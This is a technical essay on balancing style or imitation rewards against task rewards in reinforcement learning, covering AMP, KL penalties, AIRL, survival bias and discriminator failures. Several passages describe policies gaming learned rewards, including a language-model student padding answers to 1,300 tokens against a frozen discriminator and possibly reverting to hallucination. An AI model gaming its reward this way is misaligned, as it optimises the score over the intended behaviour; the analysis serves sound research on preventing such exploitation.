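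### Help with exploration

A term that changes the optimum can still be useful as a guide. When the task reward is sparse, a policy that starts with random actions may never receive any, and demonstrations can lead it to places where it will. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, built a method (POfD) for this purpose. They train a discriminator on state-action pairs and give the policy the reward

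r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ log D(s, a)

where D is the probability that the pair came from the policy. With an optimal discriminator the added term is λ log(1 + 1/t), one of the two rewards in use for generative adversarial imitation learning. So POfD has much the same structure as AMP, though its purpose is quite different. Kang and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator's actions are better than the policy's early in learning. Later, the policy should explore on its own and overtake the demonstrator.

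In POfD's experiments, a policy could far outperform the demonstration it learned from. Each policy received a single demonstration from a half-trained agent, and the simulated walkers earned a reward of 1 for each fixed distance covered. On a two-legged walker, the demonstration scored 1,701 on the simulator's full reward. POfD scored 7,687, compared with 6,717 for an agent trained directly on the full reward. Methods that relied more heavily on the demonstration tended to score near or below it. POfD's algorithm doesn't lower λ, the weight on the demonstration term, over time, so the task reward must have outweighed that term. This seems plausible because log(1 + 1/t) levels off at zero as t grows.

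Jing and colleagues got much worse results from POfD on a similar set of tasks. On a four-legged robot with a demonstration worth 1,942, POfD scored −69. Their own version with a constant penalty, which measured the divergence without a discriminator, scored −3,711, and the same penalty with a decaying weight scored −117. These scores are so far below the demonstration that a shifted optimum can't be the whole explanation, and the policies probably failed to train. Jing and colleagues propose a constraint instead, which scored 2,646. Under it, the demonstrations affect an update only while the divergence exceeds a tolerance that grows during training. They were testing their own method against rivals, but the constraint suits its purpose well because it no longer distorts the goal once the policy is close enough to the demonstrations.

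Letting the weight decay to zero has a similar effect. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) trained a player for a robotic version of the tabletop game Klask with extra rewards for staying close to the ball, moving it toward the goal and keeping it moving fast. These all shrank exponentially, leaving mainly the reward of plus or minus 1 for goals. Once the weight reaches zero, the policy optimizes only the task reward, and the extra term affects the result only through how it has already shaped the policy. Jing and colleagues point out that a decaying penalty keeps distorting the objective until then.

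Decaying the weight to zero suits an exploration aid, but it would defeat the purpose of a style reward. The robot dog vibrated its feet because the task reward allowed it. If the style weight decayed to zero, the dog might keep its natural gait for a while, or permanently if no small change improved the return, but the reward would no longer favor that gait.

### Different starting points

A language model usually starts training as an exact copy of its reference policy, so its KL penalty is zero at the first step and grows only as training on the reward moves the model away from the reference. The model therefore doesn't need the penalty to learn the reference's behavior, because it already has it.

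A simulated character usually starts with a randomly initialized network and can't even stand. The discriminator easily distinguishes its flailing from recorded motion, so the style reward is close to zero, and the policy has to learn to move naturally before the reward can keep it moving that way. Peng and colleagues make this easier by starting each episode in a pose taken from the clips, so the policy can practise from the middle of a stride before it can get there on its own. For much of training, the style reward therefore gives the policy a second thing to learn alongside the task.

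A character trained with a style reward may never match the recorded motion perfectly, because its body may be unable to reproduce some of the recorded transitions. There may then be no policy with zero mismatch, whereas a language model can always bring its KL penalty to zero by returning to its starting weights. In that case, the style reward pulls the character toward the closest movement its body allows, which may differ from anything in the clips.

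Demonstrations can also supply the starting point without entering the reward, which leaves the goal unchanged. Sohm and colleagues trained Klask players from random networks and from networks that had first learned to copy demonstrated play. When only goals earned reward, starting from the copying networks cut the share of games that ended with the player's own peg in the goal from 34 to 13 per cent. That difference is statistically uncertain because there were only five runs per condition and results varied widely between them. When the reward also covered things like distance to the ball, the copied start made no detectable difference. Demonstrations that only guide learning should behave this way, because the learner needs guidance only when the task reward gives little direction.

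### The shaping term in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) has a potential-based term inside its discriminator, and it would be easy to conclude that AIRL's reward is therefore safe to add to a task. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the discriminator as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

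where g and h are networks that learn together. The reward log D − log(1 − D) then works out as f − log π(a|s).

Fu and colleagues use the term for a different purpose, which is to infer the reward behind a set of demonstrations and reuse it in another environment. Because potential-based shaping doesn't change optimal behaviour, they can't tell from demonstrations whether they have inferred the true reward or a shaped version of it. This is harmless in the original environment, but the inferred reward for an action can include the potential of the state that the action led to there. If the action leads somewhere else in the new environment, the potentials no longer cancel and the reward may favour the wrong behaviour. The network h is meant to absorb the shaping, so that g can be reused without it.

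Fu and colleagues prove that this works under fairly narrow conditions. The environment must be deterministic, the true reward must depend only on the state, and g must take only the state as input. The transitions must also connect states richly enough to separate a function of the current state from a function of the next state. Then g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the optimal value function (the return that the best policy expects from each state) plus a constant. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also limits the result to state-only rewards. The guarantee does not hold if g also takes the action as input, as in the formula above.

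The proof does not cover adding the learned reward to a separate task reward. Adding g changes the goal, because g estimates what the demonstrator wanted. Someone who wanted only guidance could add just γh(s′) − h(s). By the 1999 theorem, this term would steer the policy toward states from which the demonstrator did well without changing which policy is best.

### Survival bias

In a run that never ends, the constant c in Fu and colleagues' result doesn't change which policy is best, because adding c to every step is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. But many simulations stop when the character falls or reaches its target, and the reward afterwards is zero. A positive constant then encourages the policy to keep the run going, and a negative one encourages it to end the run, as may have happened with the log-ratio reward on the arcade games.

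Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show that discriminator rewards have this bias built in. The reward −log(1 − D), where D is now the probability that a pair came from the expert, is always positive, and the reward log D is always negative. They illustrate the positive case with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. For a discriminator trained on that policy, D is 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2 and 2/3 for the step to the goal. The step back never occurs in the expert's data and earns about zero. With γ = 0.99 and natural logarithms, the totals are

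- expert's route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78
- route with the loop: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The detour earns more although the discriminator gives the wrong step nothing, because the policy gets paid a second time for a correct step.

Kostrikov and colleagues also measured how well a policy can perform from the bias alone. They trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a discriminator that output 0.5 for every input. The hopper reached about a third of the expert's return with no demonstrations, because it received the same positive reward for each step without falling. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block in as few steps as possible, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

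They address this by treating the end of a run as a separate state, which the discriminator scores like any other. The discriminator can then learn whether the expert finishes early or keeps going. A KL penalty on a language model already accounts for when the model stops, because stopping is a token with a probability under the reference policy.

AMP also rewards survival. At thirty steps a second, a policy that matches the clips collects about 22 points of style reward per second before weighting. In most of Peng and colleagues' tasks, the run ends when any part of the body except the feet touches the ground, and the policy stops collecting reward.

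AMP failed to learn a front flip when Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to imitate a single 1.65-second clip with no task reward. The humanoid learned to shuffle forward and avoid falling instead. Its average pose error, measured as the distance between matching joints after aligning the two motions in time, was 0.425 metres, compared with 0.278 for a method that tracks the clip pose by pose. Peng and colleagues call the shuffle a local optimum. A proper flip would presumably score higher, but a half-learned flip ends in a fall and loses the reward the humanoid would have earned afterward. The tracking method can end a run as soon as the pose strays too far from the clip, so shuffling earns little reward. AMP can't use that rule because it doesn't match the character's pose to a particular moment in the clip.

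Survival bias is probably not the only cause. The front flip also gave the tracking method its largest error, and AMP learned a side flip with a smaller error than tracking did (0.124 metres against 0.191). Still, even without a task reward, the character learned to collect style reward without performing the movement in the clip.

### Finding out which role a term plays

The most direct test is to set the weight on the style reward (w_S) or the KL penalty (β) to zero late in training and continue. If the term was only a guide, the behaviour should not change. If the task return rises while the gait or the prose deteriorates, the term was part of the goal. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence, because a policy that has almost stopped exploring may stay where it is under any reward. Training therefore needs to continue for a long time after the term is removed, preferably with some extra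 randomness in the actions.

Another test is to train from scratch with several style-reward weights. If the style reward only guides learning, it should mainly affect how fast the policy learns, so final task returns should be about the same once every run has had time to finish. If the final task return keeps falling as the weight rises, the style reward conflicts with the task.

To test for survival bias, one can instead add a constant to the style reward at every step, or subtract one. If all runs have the same length, this can't change which policy is best. If runs can end early and the behaviour changes, the policy was responding partly to the sign of the reward. Replacing the discriminator with a constant, as Kostrikov and colleagues did with the hopper, roughly shows how much of the performance comes from survival alone. For the front flip, one could also let every run continue to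 its full length after a fall, as Peng and colleagues already do for rolling and getting up. If the character still shuffled, something other than avoiding the end of the run would have to explain it.

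## How much should style count against the task?

A reward term influences the policy through the differences in return it creates between behaviours the policy can reach, and its weight only multiplies those differences. A term that gives nearly the same reward for every behaviour has little influence, however large its weight. With equal weights, either the style term or the task term can therefore dominate, depending on the reward formulas, the reference data and the state of the discriminator.

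### What a weight multiplies

Suppose that switching from one behaviour to another raises the task return by ΔG and lowers the style return by ΔS. The switch pays when

w_G ΔG > w_S ΔS

Multiplying a reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten.

The heading task in AMP shows how much the differences can vary. The character must move in a given direction at a target speed v*, and its task reward is exp(−0.25 (v* − v)²), where v is its speed in that direction. Suppose the clips contain only walking at 1 metre per second. The character can keep walking at that speed or match the target with a faster gait that is not in the clips. With an optimal discriminator, steady walking earns a style reward of 0.75 and the faster gait earns 0.

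| Target speed (m/s) | Task reward for walking | Task reward gained by the faster gait | w_G/w_S above which the faster gait pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

At equal weights, style outweighs the task by twelve to one when the target speed is 1.5 metres per second. The task outweighs style when the target speed is above about 3.4 metres per second.

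The balance between style and task also depends on the scale inside the task reward's exponential. In *MESSI*, Peng, Zou and colleagues (2026; not the Peng of AMP) trained a simulated footballer with a style reward for each skill. With a fixed tolerance of 1 metre per second, a character told to move at 0.5 metres per second could earn 0.88 of the full velocity reward by standing still. They made the tolerance shrink with the commanded speed, which cut that figure to 0.14. The gain from obeying the command rose from 0.12 to 0.86 with the same reward weights.

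More systematic evidence comes from DeepMimic, a 2018 method that rewards a character for matching a clip pose by pose. Its reward is a weighted sum of five exponentials, one each for errors in pose, joint velocity, root velocity, hand and foot positions, and centre of mass. In *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) trained it with six settings on more than an hour of varied motion. Four settings had identical weights and differed only in the scales inside the exponentials. Two of these learned fast and tracked accurately, one tracked accurately but learned slowly, and one did badly on every measure. Another setting kept the scales of a good one but cut the pose weight from 0.5 to 0.2 and tripled the centre-of-mass weight, and still did well. These are all tracking terms, and each setting probably had only one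 run, since a run took about a week, but the scales clearly mattered more than the weights over the range tested.

The horizon also affects the balance between style and task. At a discount factor of 0.99, a constant reward given at every step of an endless run adds up to 100 times its value. With equal weights, a single bonus of 1 for hitting a target therefore adds no more to the total than an increase of 0.01 in the style reward at every step. Designers often reward the event repeatedly instead. In Peng and colleagues' striking task, the reward is at most 0.6 before the hit and stays at 1 for every step after it. The footballer in *MESSI* likewise keeps receiving its reward for the ball's launch velocity until the end of the run.

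Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for tasks and 0.95 for imitating single clips. At thirty steps a second, a reward three seconds away keeps 40 per cent of its value at 0.99 and 1 per cent at 0.95. A low discount factor therefore favours style whenever the task reward comes late.

The influence of style also changes during training, even if w_S stays fixed. Suppose one movement is better than another, and consider three stages of the discriminator:

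- If it scores them −0.95 and −1, because both still look obviously simulated, AMP's formula gives style rewards of 0.05 and 0.
- If it scores them 0 and −1, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.
- If it scores them +0.1 and −0.1, because it can hardly distinguish either from the clips, the rewards are 0.80 and 0.70.

The difference grows from 0.05 to 0.75 and then falls to 0.10. The penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output also affects this difference. A larger coefficient should make the scores of similar movements more alike, so raising it has partly the same effect as lowering the style weight. Peng and colleagues set the coefficient to 10. Zhang and colleagues used 5 for a humanoid and 0.1 for a robot in their own AMP runs.

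### What the data does to the price of the task

The table assumed clips of walking only. If the clips also showed running, the faster gait would earn style reward too, and the character would lose little of that reward by speeding up. The amount of style reward lost to the task therefore depends on the reference data as much as on the weights.

The returns on AMP's heading task, given earlier, fit this. At equal weights, the character scored 0.90 with varied locomotion clips and only 0.46 with walking clips. The walking set had 230 seconds of motion from five people, but it didn't cover the faster speeds. Policies trained only on running clips couldn't match the slower targets. The locomotion set seems to be the walking and running sets combined, since their clip counts and durations add up to its totals.

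If the targets are evenly spread between 1 and 5 metres per second, a character that always walks at 1 would average a task reward of 0.44, close to the measured 0.46. But by the table's figures, at equal weights, a faster gait would earn more total reward for targets above 3.4 metres per second, and the walking-only policies never learned one. This calculation compares two finished gaits, whereas training has to pass through clumsy gaits in between, which would earn little style reward and often end in a fall. The style reward may therefore keep a policy closer to the data than its weight alone would suggest, because the policy never finds the higher-reward gait.

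The heading task returns of 0.94 with zombie-like shuffling and 0.89 with stealthy walking are not comparable with the others, because Peng and colleagues fixed the target speed for these styles at 1 metre per second. A character could earn 0.78 at that target by standing still, so the high returns don't show that a narrow style does not reduce task performance. On tasks that were the same for both datasets, the return was lower with the zombie clip, falling from 0.63 to 0.50 for reaching a location and from 0.78 to 0.60 for dribbling a ball.

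In another experiment, the character had to walk in a given direction while holding its right hand at a given height. The two halves of the task had equal weight, and no clip showed both at once.

| Motion clips | Return for heading | Return for waving |
|---|---|---|
| Waving only | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Walking only | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With walking clips only, the policy mostly ignored the hand. With waving clips only, it moved in a clumsy shuffle, so in that case the task did pull it away from the data. The reward formulas may explain part of this difference. The waving reward is exp(−16 (y − y*)²), where y is the hand's height in metres and y* is the target. When the hand is half a metre too low, the reward is only 0.02, and raising the hand slightly adds almost nothing. The heading reward is far more gradual, and even a poor gait earns a good share of it.

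Peng and colleagues varied the data but not the weights, so their results can't show how much speed a larger w_G would have bought. (A later section describes an ablation of the weight itself, in music accompaniment.)

### The weights people use

Later work uses a fairly wide range of weights. *In-between Motion Generation Based Multi-Style Quadruped Robot Locomotion* (2025) trains a four-legged robot and appears to weight style four times as heavily as the task.

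| Work | Task | Style | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, all tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Escontrela and colleagues, robot dog | 0.35 | 0.65 | none |
| *In-between Motion Generation*, robot dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | small regularization terms |
| Zhang and colleagues, AMP with steering | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Peng, Zou and colleagues, most football skills | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| the same, shooting and passing | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 for leg pose |
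| the same, heading the ball | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 for upper-body pose |

Both robot papers give style more weight than the task, plausibly because an unnatural gait can damage a real machine. But the weights aren't directly comparable across papers, because the task rewards respond differently to the same error. *In-between Motion Generation* uses exp(−4 × squared velocity error) for its task reward, so an error of 0.5 metres per second lowers the weighted task reward by 0.13. The same error lowers it by only 0.03 in AMP's heading task, even though AMP gives the task a much larger weight. At an error of 2 metres per second, AMP's reduction is larger, at 0.32 compared with 0.20, because the robot's task reward is already almost zero and can't fall much further.

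The style rewards also differ. AMP's never exceeds 1, while Peng, Zou and colleagues use −log(1 − D), which their code limits to about 9.2. For two comparison systems, they use twice that formula with no stated limit. At the same nominal weight of 0.5, a policy that finds movements the discriminator scores highly could receive far more from these style rewards than from AMP's. An earlier section showed that the ratio of weights and the shape of the style reward together determine when a policy stops imitating the data.

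### Separate estimates for each objective

One alternative to a fixed sum is to put the objectives on a common scale before combining them. Policy updates use advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. In the usual method, the program adds the weighted rewards first and computes one advantage from the total. It can instead train a separate value estimate for each objective, compute an advantage A_j for each, and combine them as

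A = Σ_j w_j (A_j − mean_j) / σ_j

where mean_j and σ_j are the average and the standard deviation of that objective's advantages in the current batch. Multiplying one reward by ten now changes nothing, because σ_j grows tenfold as well.

In *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control* (2023), Xu, Shang and colleagues developed a multi-objective method of this kind for characters that do several things at once. For example, a single policy learns to move about while aiming a weapon, using two sets of reference motion and two task rewards. Peng, Zou and colleagues adopted the approach for the footballer because, when rewards are simply added together, their effective weights drift as the reward scales change during training.

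Their specialist policies did far better than two comparison systems that used a plain sum with weights of 0.5. The specialists sent the ball in the right direction, fast enough and with the correct foot, in 80 per cent of shots, while the comparison systems did so in 3 and 4 per cent. The specialists also trapped the ball in 97 per cent of attempts, against 24 and 31 per cent for the comparison systems.

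Little of this can be credited to the separate advantages, though, because each comparison system had to learn all eight skills in one policy, without the specialists' staged training or improved optimizer. The specialists also trained on about 32 billion samples in total, versus fewer than 1 billion for each comparison system. The figures measure task success, not naturalness, so they also don't show how style was affected.

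Normalizing by σ_j gives each objective an effective weight of w_j/σ_j, which changes from batch to batch, so the policy no longer maximizes any fixed sum of rewards. It can also amplify noise. If the discriminator can barely distinguish the policy's movements from the clips, the style advantages will be small and mostly noise. The style term would then fade in a plain sum, but normalizing scales the noise up to full size. Normalizing makes a weight of 0.5 mean roughly the same thing throughout training, but it doesn't determine what the weight should be.

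### Letting a discriminator do the weighting

Zhang and colleagues replace the weighted sum with an adversarial differential discriminator (ADD), which takes the errors on all objectives as one list. For a character tracking a clip, these are the differences in position, rotation and velocity between its body and the clip at the same moment. The discriminator learns to tell this list from a list of zeros, its only positive example. The policy's reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output. How strongly D responds to each error serves as that error's current weight.

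These weights adapt during training. In a small demonstration, a network had to fit a wave that oscillates faster with distance from the origin, and each of 512 data points counted as a separate objective. The discriminator's weights were random at first. Once the network could fit the slow part of the wave, the weights shifted to the points further out, where the errors were still large.

Zhang and colleagues tested ADD on a mixture of imitation and task by adding steering commands. ADD's discriminator received the speed errors along with the other errors, while AMP and DeepMimic summed the task and imitation rewards, each with a weight of 0.5.

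| Method | Position error, run (m) | Velocity error, run (m/s) | Position error, walk (m) | Velocity error, walk (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP | 0.188 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 0.374 |
| DeepMimic | 0.048 | 0.882 | 0.034 | 0.411 |
| ADD | 0.029 | 0.803 | 0.024 | 0.274 |

AMP doesn't try to follow a clip moment by moment, so its position errors are expected. Compared with AMP on steering, ADD was clearly better for walking and about equal for running. ADD also improved on DeepMimic in all four columns, which merely shifting weight between task and imitation would not normally do. But Zhang and colleagues report only one pair of weights for AMP and DeepMimic, and a better pair might have narrowed the gap.

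ADD also needed a weight. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the steering errors by 50 before passing them to the discriminator. They don't explain why they chose 50, but a weakness they report elsewhere suggests a reason. ADD tracks the pelvis's position poorly in some forward movements. In a plain running clip, its position error was 0.165 metres, against 0.013 for DeepMimic. They suspect that the pelvis position gets too little emphasis because it makes up only three of the discriminator's many inputs, and the gradient penalty keeps the discriminator from responding strongly to any small group of inputs. The steering errors would have the same problem, and multiplying them by 50 would compensate.

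The method also requires a known target for every quantity, so that zero error means success. This works for tracking a clip or following a speed command, but not for AMP's usual purpose, where the character has no particular pose to match at a given moment.

### How language-model training sets β

The weight β on a KL penalty has the same scaling problem as w_S. In the earlier example with two answers, where only B earns a reward, the best policy at β = 1 gives B 23 per cent of the time, at a divergence of 0.07 nats. Doubling the reward for B from 1 to 2 at the same β raises B's share to 45 per cent and the divergence to 0.41 nats. Learned rewards have no natural unit, so a β that works with one reward model may be far too weak with another.

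The simplest approach is to fix β in advance and accept whatever divergence results. The second is to adjust β during training until the divergence reaches a target. Ziegler and colleagues did this with the update

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e), with e = (KL − target)/target

where e is limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 12, β rises by 2 per cent per update and would double in about 35 updates. If the policy is below the target, β falls and the reward gets more influence.

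A KL budget states the same aim as a constraint:

maximize expected reward, subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ κ

The best policy is still the exponential tilt of the reference, with β set so that the divergence equals the budget κ. In the example, a budget of 0.07 nats gives B a share of 23 per cent whether its reward is 1 or 2, because β doubles when the reward does. The designer therefore chooses a distance from the reference, and that choice determines the exchange rate between reward and divergence.

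Setting a target or budget for KL divergence still leaves open how much divergence is right, and Ziegler and colleagues used different targets even for their two style tasks. But KL divergence is measured in fixed units, so runs with different reward models can aim for the same value. A later section covers a theoretical formula for the coefficient when the reward is a proxy correlated with the true one.

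### Why a style score is a poor gauge

One could adjust w_S the same way, raising it whenever the average style reward fell below a target, but that average depends on the discriminator as well as the policy.

The reference in a KL penalty never changes, so a given policy's measured divergence stays the same throughout training, apart from sampling error. At the optimum, a larger β never increases the divergence, so the controller can raise β when the divergence is too high and lower β when it is too low.

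A co-trained discriminator keeps changing. Suppose the target for the average style reward is 0.6 and the policy currently earns 0.7. If the discriminator then improves and the average drops to 0.5, the controller will raise w_S, although the character moves exactly as before. If the policy instead produces an odd movement that the discriminator wrongly scores as natural, the average rises and the controller lowers w_S, as if the motion had improved. The gradient penalty also affects the average, so the same target could mean quite different things in two projects.

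The score also gives little information far from the reference, where AMP's reward has levelled off and a slightly wrong gait can score as low as a wildly wrong one. To get comparable scores, a designer could train a discriminator from scratch on each saved policy, with the same settings and amount of data. This would be slow but would remove the effect of the discriminator's history.

The task return is easier to use as a gauge, because a fixed formula calculates it. This suggests putting the constraint there:

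maximize style return J_S, subject to task return J_G ≥ c

In practice, the policy trains on r_S + λ r_G, and after each batch the program updates the multiplier λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η (c − J_G))

where η is a small step size. While the character falls short of the floor c, λ rises and the task counts for more. Once it exceeds the floor, λ falls and style takes over. So λ does the work of w_G/w_S, and the designer chooses an acceptable level of performance, such as an average speed error, in place of the weights.

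The policy should be able to reach the floor using motions like those in the data. If a character with only walking clips has to reach an average task reward of 0.9 at a target of 3 metres per second, λ will climb past 1.2, the value in the first table, until the character uses a gait outside the clips. If no policy can reach the floor, λ grows without limit and the style term loses all influence. A floor on the task therefore makes sense when the task has a clear minimum standard and style is a preference, but it is risky when the style reward is there to stop the policy from exploiting a simulator.

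In that case, the limit should apply to the departure from the reference. Jing and colleagues' constraint, which did well in the tests described earlier, limits that departure. They could set a tolerance for the divergence because they measured it without a discriminator.

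## What happens when the policy gets ahead of the discriminator?

When the policy changes faster than the discriminator, it can raise its style reward without getting any closer to the reference, because the discriminator was trained on an earlier policy's behaviour and its scores for newer behaviour are unreliable. If the discriminator gets too far ahead instead, it gives everything the policy does a low score, and the reward no longer distinguishes better attempts from worse ones.

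### How a policy exploits a stale discriminator

1. The discriminator trains on recorded behaviour and on samples from the policy. Its loss counts errors on those two sets only, so its output elsewhere depends on how the network happens to generalize.
2. The policy trains against the score and shifts probability toward whatever scores higher.
3. Some of that behaviour lies outside both sets. Its score is an extrapolation, which may be too low or too high.
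4. The policy drops behaviours with low scores and repeats those with high scores, so it collects the errors in its favour.
5. The average score rises, although the behaviour may be getting worse.
6. If the discriminator now trains on the new samples, it learns to score them low. If it doesn't, the policy goes further in the same direction.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, measured how an AMP discriminator extrapolates. They disturbed recorded walking by increasing amounts and scored the results with the discriminator. The average score correctly fell with distance from the recordings, but at every distance the scores varied widely relative to their average. Policy optimization can therefore still find motions that score well despite being far from the recordings.

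Even a perfect discriminator becomes exploitable once it is out of date. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, give an example in which the reference chooses A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the policy does the reverse. With the log-ratio reward, A scores log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and B scores −1.39, a gap of 2.77. If the discriminator is updated along with the policy, this gap shrinks as the policy chooses A more often. The gap is zero when the policy chooses A 80 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent B scores 1.56 higher than A. A frozen discriminator would keep scoring A 2.77 higher than B, pushing the policy towards choosing only A. Its scores were correct when it was last trained, but a style reward only works as a divergence penalty while the discriminator is updated to match the current policy.

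### Four faults in a discriminator

A misleading score can have several causes, and more training on the policy's current samples cures only one of them.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect of more training on current samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | The policy has changed since the discriminator last trained | Cures it |
| Forgetting | The discriminator stops training on behaviour the policy has given up, and its score for that behaviour drifts | No help until the behaviour returns |
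| Missing inputs | Good and bad behaviour look nearly the same in the features the discriminator receives | Little or none |
| Overfitting | The discriminator memorizes particular samples | Makes it worse |

### Lag

The clearest test of lag comes from language models. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat using only its written answers. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the small model, or student, is the policy, and GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, is the reference. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer. It gives each answer a score D and minimizes

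−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This trains it to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

Ma and colleagues prove that an optimal discriminator's score for an answer is the log-ratio of its probabilities under the teacher and the student, plus a constant for each prompt. This is the log-ratio reward again, so the score acts as a KL penalty toward the teacher.

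Chi and colleagues compared two ways of training the discriminator. In both, the student first trained for one pass through the data to copy the teacher's answers. In standard GAD, the discriminator also trained during that pass, and the two then trained together for two more. In the other version, the student paused after the first pass while the discriminator trained on the student's answers for two passes. Chi and colleagues then froze the discriminator and trained the student against it.

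The student began to exploit the frozen discriminator's reward after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher's answers to the test prompts average 329. The student did not show this behavior with the co-trained discriminator over about 2,400 steps, roughly 1,600 of them adversarial.

The frozen discriminator had trained for two full passes on one student's answers, so it was not undertrained, but it can't have seen many answers as long as 1,300 tokens. Students trained only to copy the teacher mostly wrote answers of around 320 tokens, slightly shorter than the teacher's. The discriminator may therefore have learned that longer answers are more likely to be the teacher's, which would have been roughly true near 320 tokens but badly wrong at 1,300.

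Answers still got longer with co-training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 345 tokens before training and 414 after GAD, moving further from the teacher's average of 329. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, which could hide some of the drift. Still, 414 tokens is a mild drift compared with answers of 1,300. GPT-4o, as judge, also scored the GAD student above one trained only to copy the teacher (50.8 against 49.2, where 50 means as good as GPT-4o's own answers).

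### Forgetting

GAD trains its discriminator only on the latest student's answers. Ma and colleagues describe a student that can give a correct answer, a hallucinated one or an unhelpful refusal. If the student switches from hallucinating to refusing, the discriminator no longer trains on hallucinated answers. Its score for them can then rise as its weights keep changing, and the student could earn a good reward by going back to hallucinating.

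Their remedy is to keep a pool of 4,096 past comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from the pool and half from fresh answers, so training the discriminator takes no more compute than before. The student still trains only on fresh answers.

Ma and colleagues tested this on two students with three judge models and four sets of prompts. The pool scored higher than plain GAD in all 24 combinations, and the average gain for each student-judge pair ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 points. The combinations share prompts and training runs, so they are far from independent, but three paired runs per student make a chance result less likely.

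They also recorded how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's fresh one, just before each update. An accuracy below 50 per cent means the student has got ahead. In a single run of 748 updates, this happened 6 times with plain GAD and once with the pool. Average accuracy was about 90 per cent in both cases, so even without the pool, the student was rarely ahead and never for long.

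These results don't show that old exploits return, and the pool would do little to prevent it if they did. It covers only the last 16 steps, about 2 per cent of the adversarial training, so an exploit that the student gave up 100 steps ago is no longer in the pool. The gain may come from averaging over several recent versions of the student, which makes the score depend less on any one batch. To test for forgetting directly, one could save examples of each exploit and track their scores for the rest of training.

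### Missing inputs

A discriminator can be fully up to date and still miss a difference that its inputs barely show. This probably explains why Peng and colleagues' character, described earlier, held a fixed pose instead of rolling when its discriminator had no velocity features. The remaining inputs were joint angles and the positions of the hands and feet at two moments a thirtieth of a second apart. In a real roll these change only slightly in that time, and in a held pose they don't change at all. Velocity features make the difference obvious, because a rolling body turns quickly and a still one has zero velocity.

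According to the theory in the earlier section, the fixed pose should have failed even without velocities. The roll clip lasts 2.02 seconds, or about 60 transitions. A character that holds one pose from the clip repeats a single transition, about 60 times as often as it occurs in the clip. An optimal discriminator would give it a style reward of only 0.03. Either the real discriminator couldn't distinguish that pose from its neighbours in the clip, or clumsy attempts at rolling earned even less and the character never improved beyond them.

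Adding the velocities helped much more than more frequent updates or a larger buffer of past samples would have. But designers have to know which feature is missing, and they usually find out by watching the policy exploit its absence.

### Overfitting and perfect separation

A discriminator that trains too long against one policy can learn to separate the policy's samples from the recordings perfectly. Diwan and colleagues stopped training AMP walking policies after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples and retrained a discriminator against each one. Each discriminator reached 100 per cent accuracy within 75 training iterations. Its output for the policy's motion fell to zero, which classifies the motion as simulated with full confidence, and small changes in the motion no longer affected the output.

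As an earlier section noted, a policy can't learn style from such a reward, because every motion scores the same.

The discriminator's perfect accuracy could come from memorized samples or from a real difference between simulated and recorded bodies. Testing it on unseen clips would help distinguish the two, but the reward goes flat in either case.

The experiments with GAD also suggest that a stronger discriminator is not always better. When Chi and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with one of 7 billion, the 3-billion student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. A 7-billion student lost only 0.3 points with a 14-billion discriminator. Skipping the student's first pass of copying lowered the 7-billion student's score by 1.1 points, which they attribute to the discriminator telling the two sources apart too easily at the start. Skipping the discriminator's first pass was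 worse. The student scored 49.0, no better than the one that had only copied, because the discriminator started out too weak to give useful feedback.

A GAD student can still learn when the discriminator can nearly always tell its answers from the teacher's. Its reward is the raw, uncapped score, and only the differences in score among its eight answers matter. One answer may score clearly above the rest even when all eight score below the teacher's. AMP's style reward is zero for every score of −1 or below, so a character whose motions are just as easy to detect may have no such differences to learn from.

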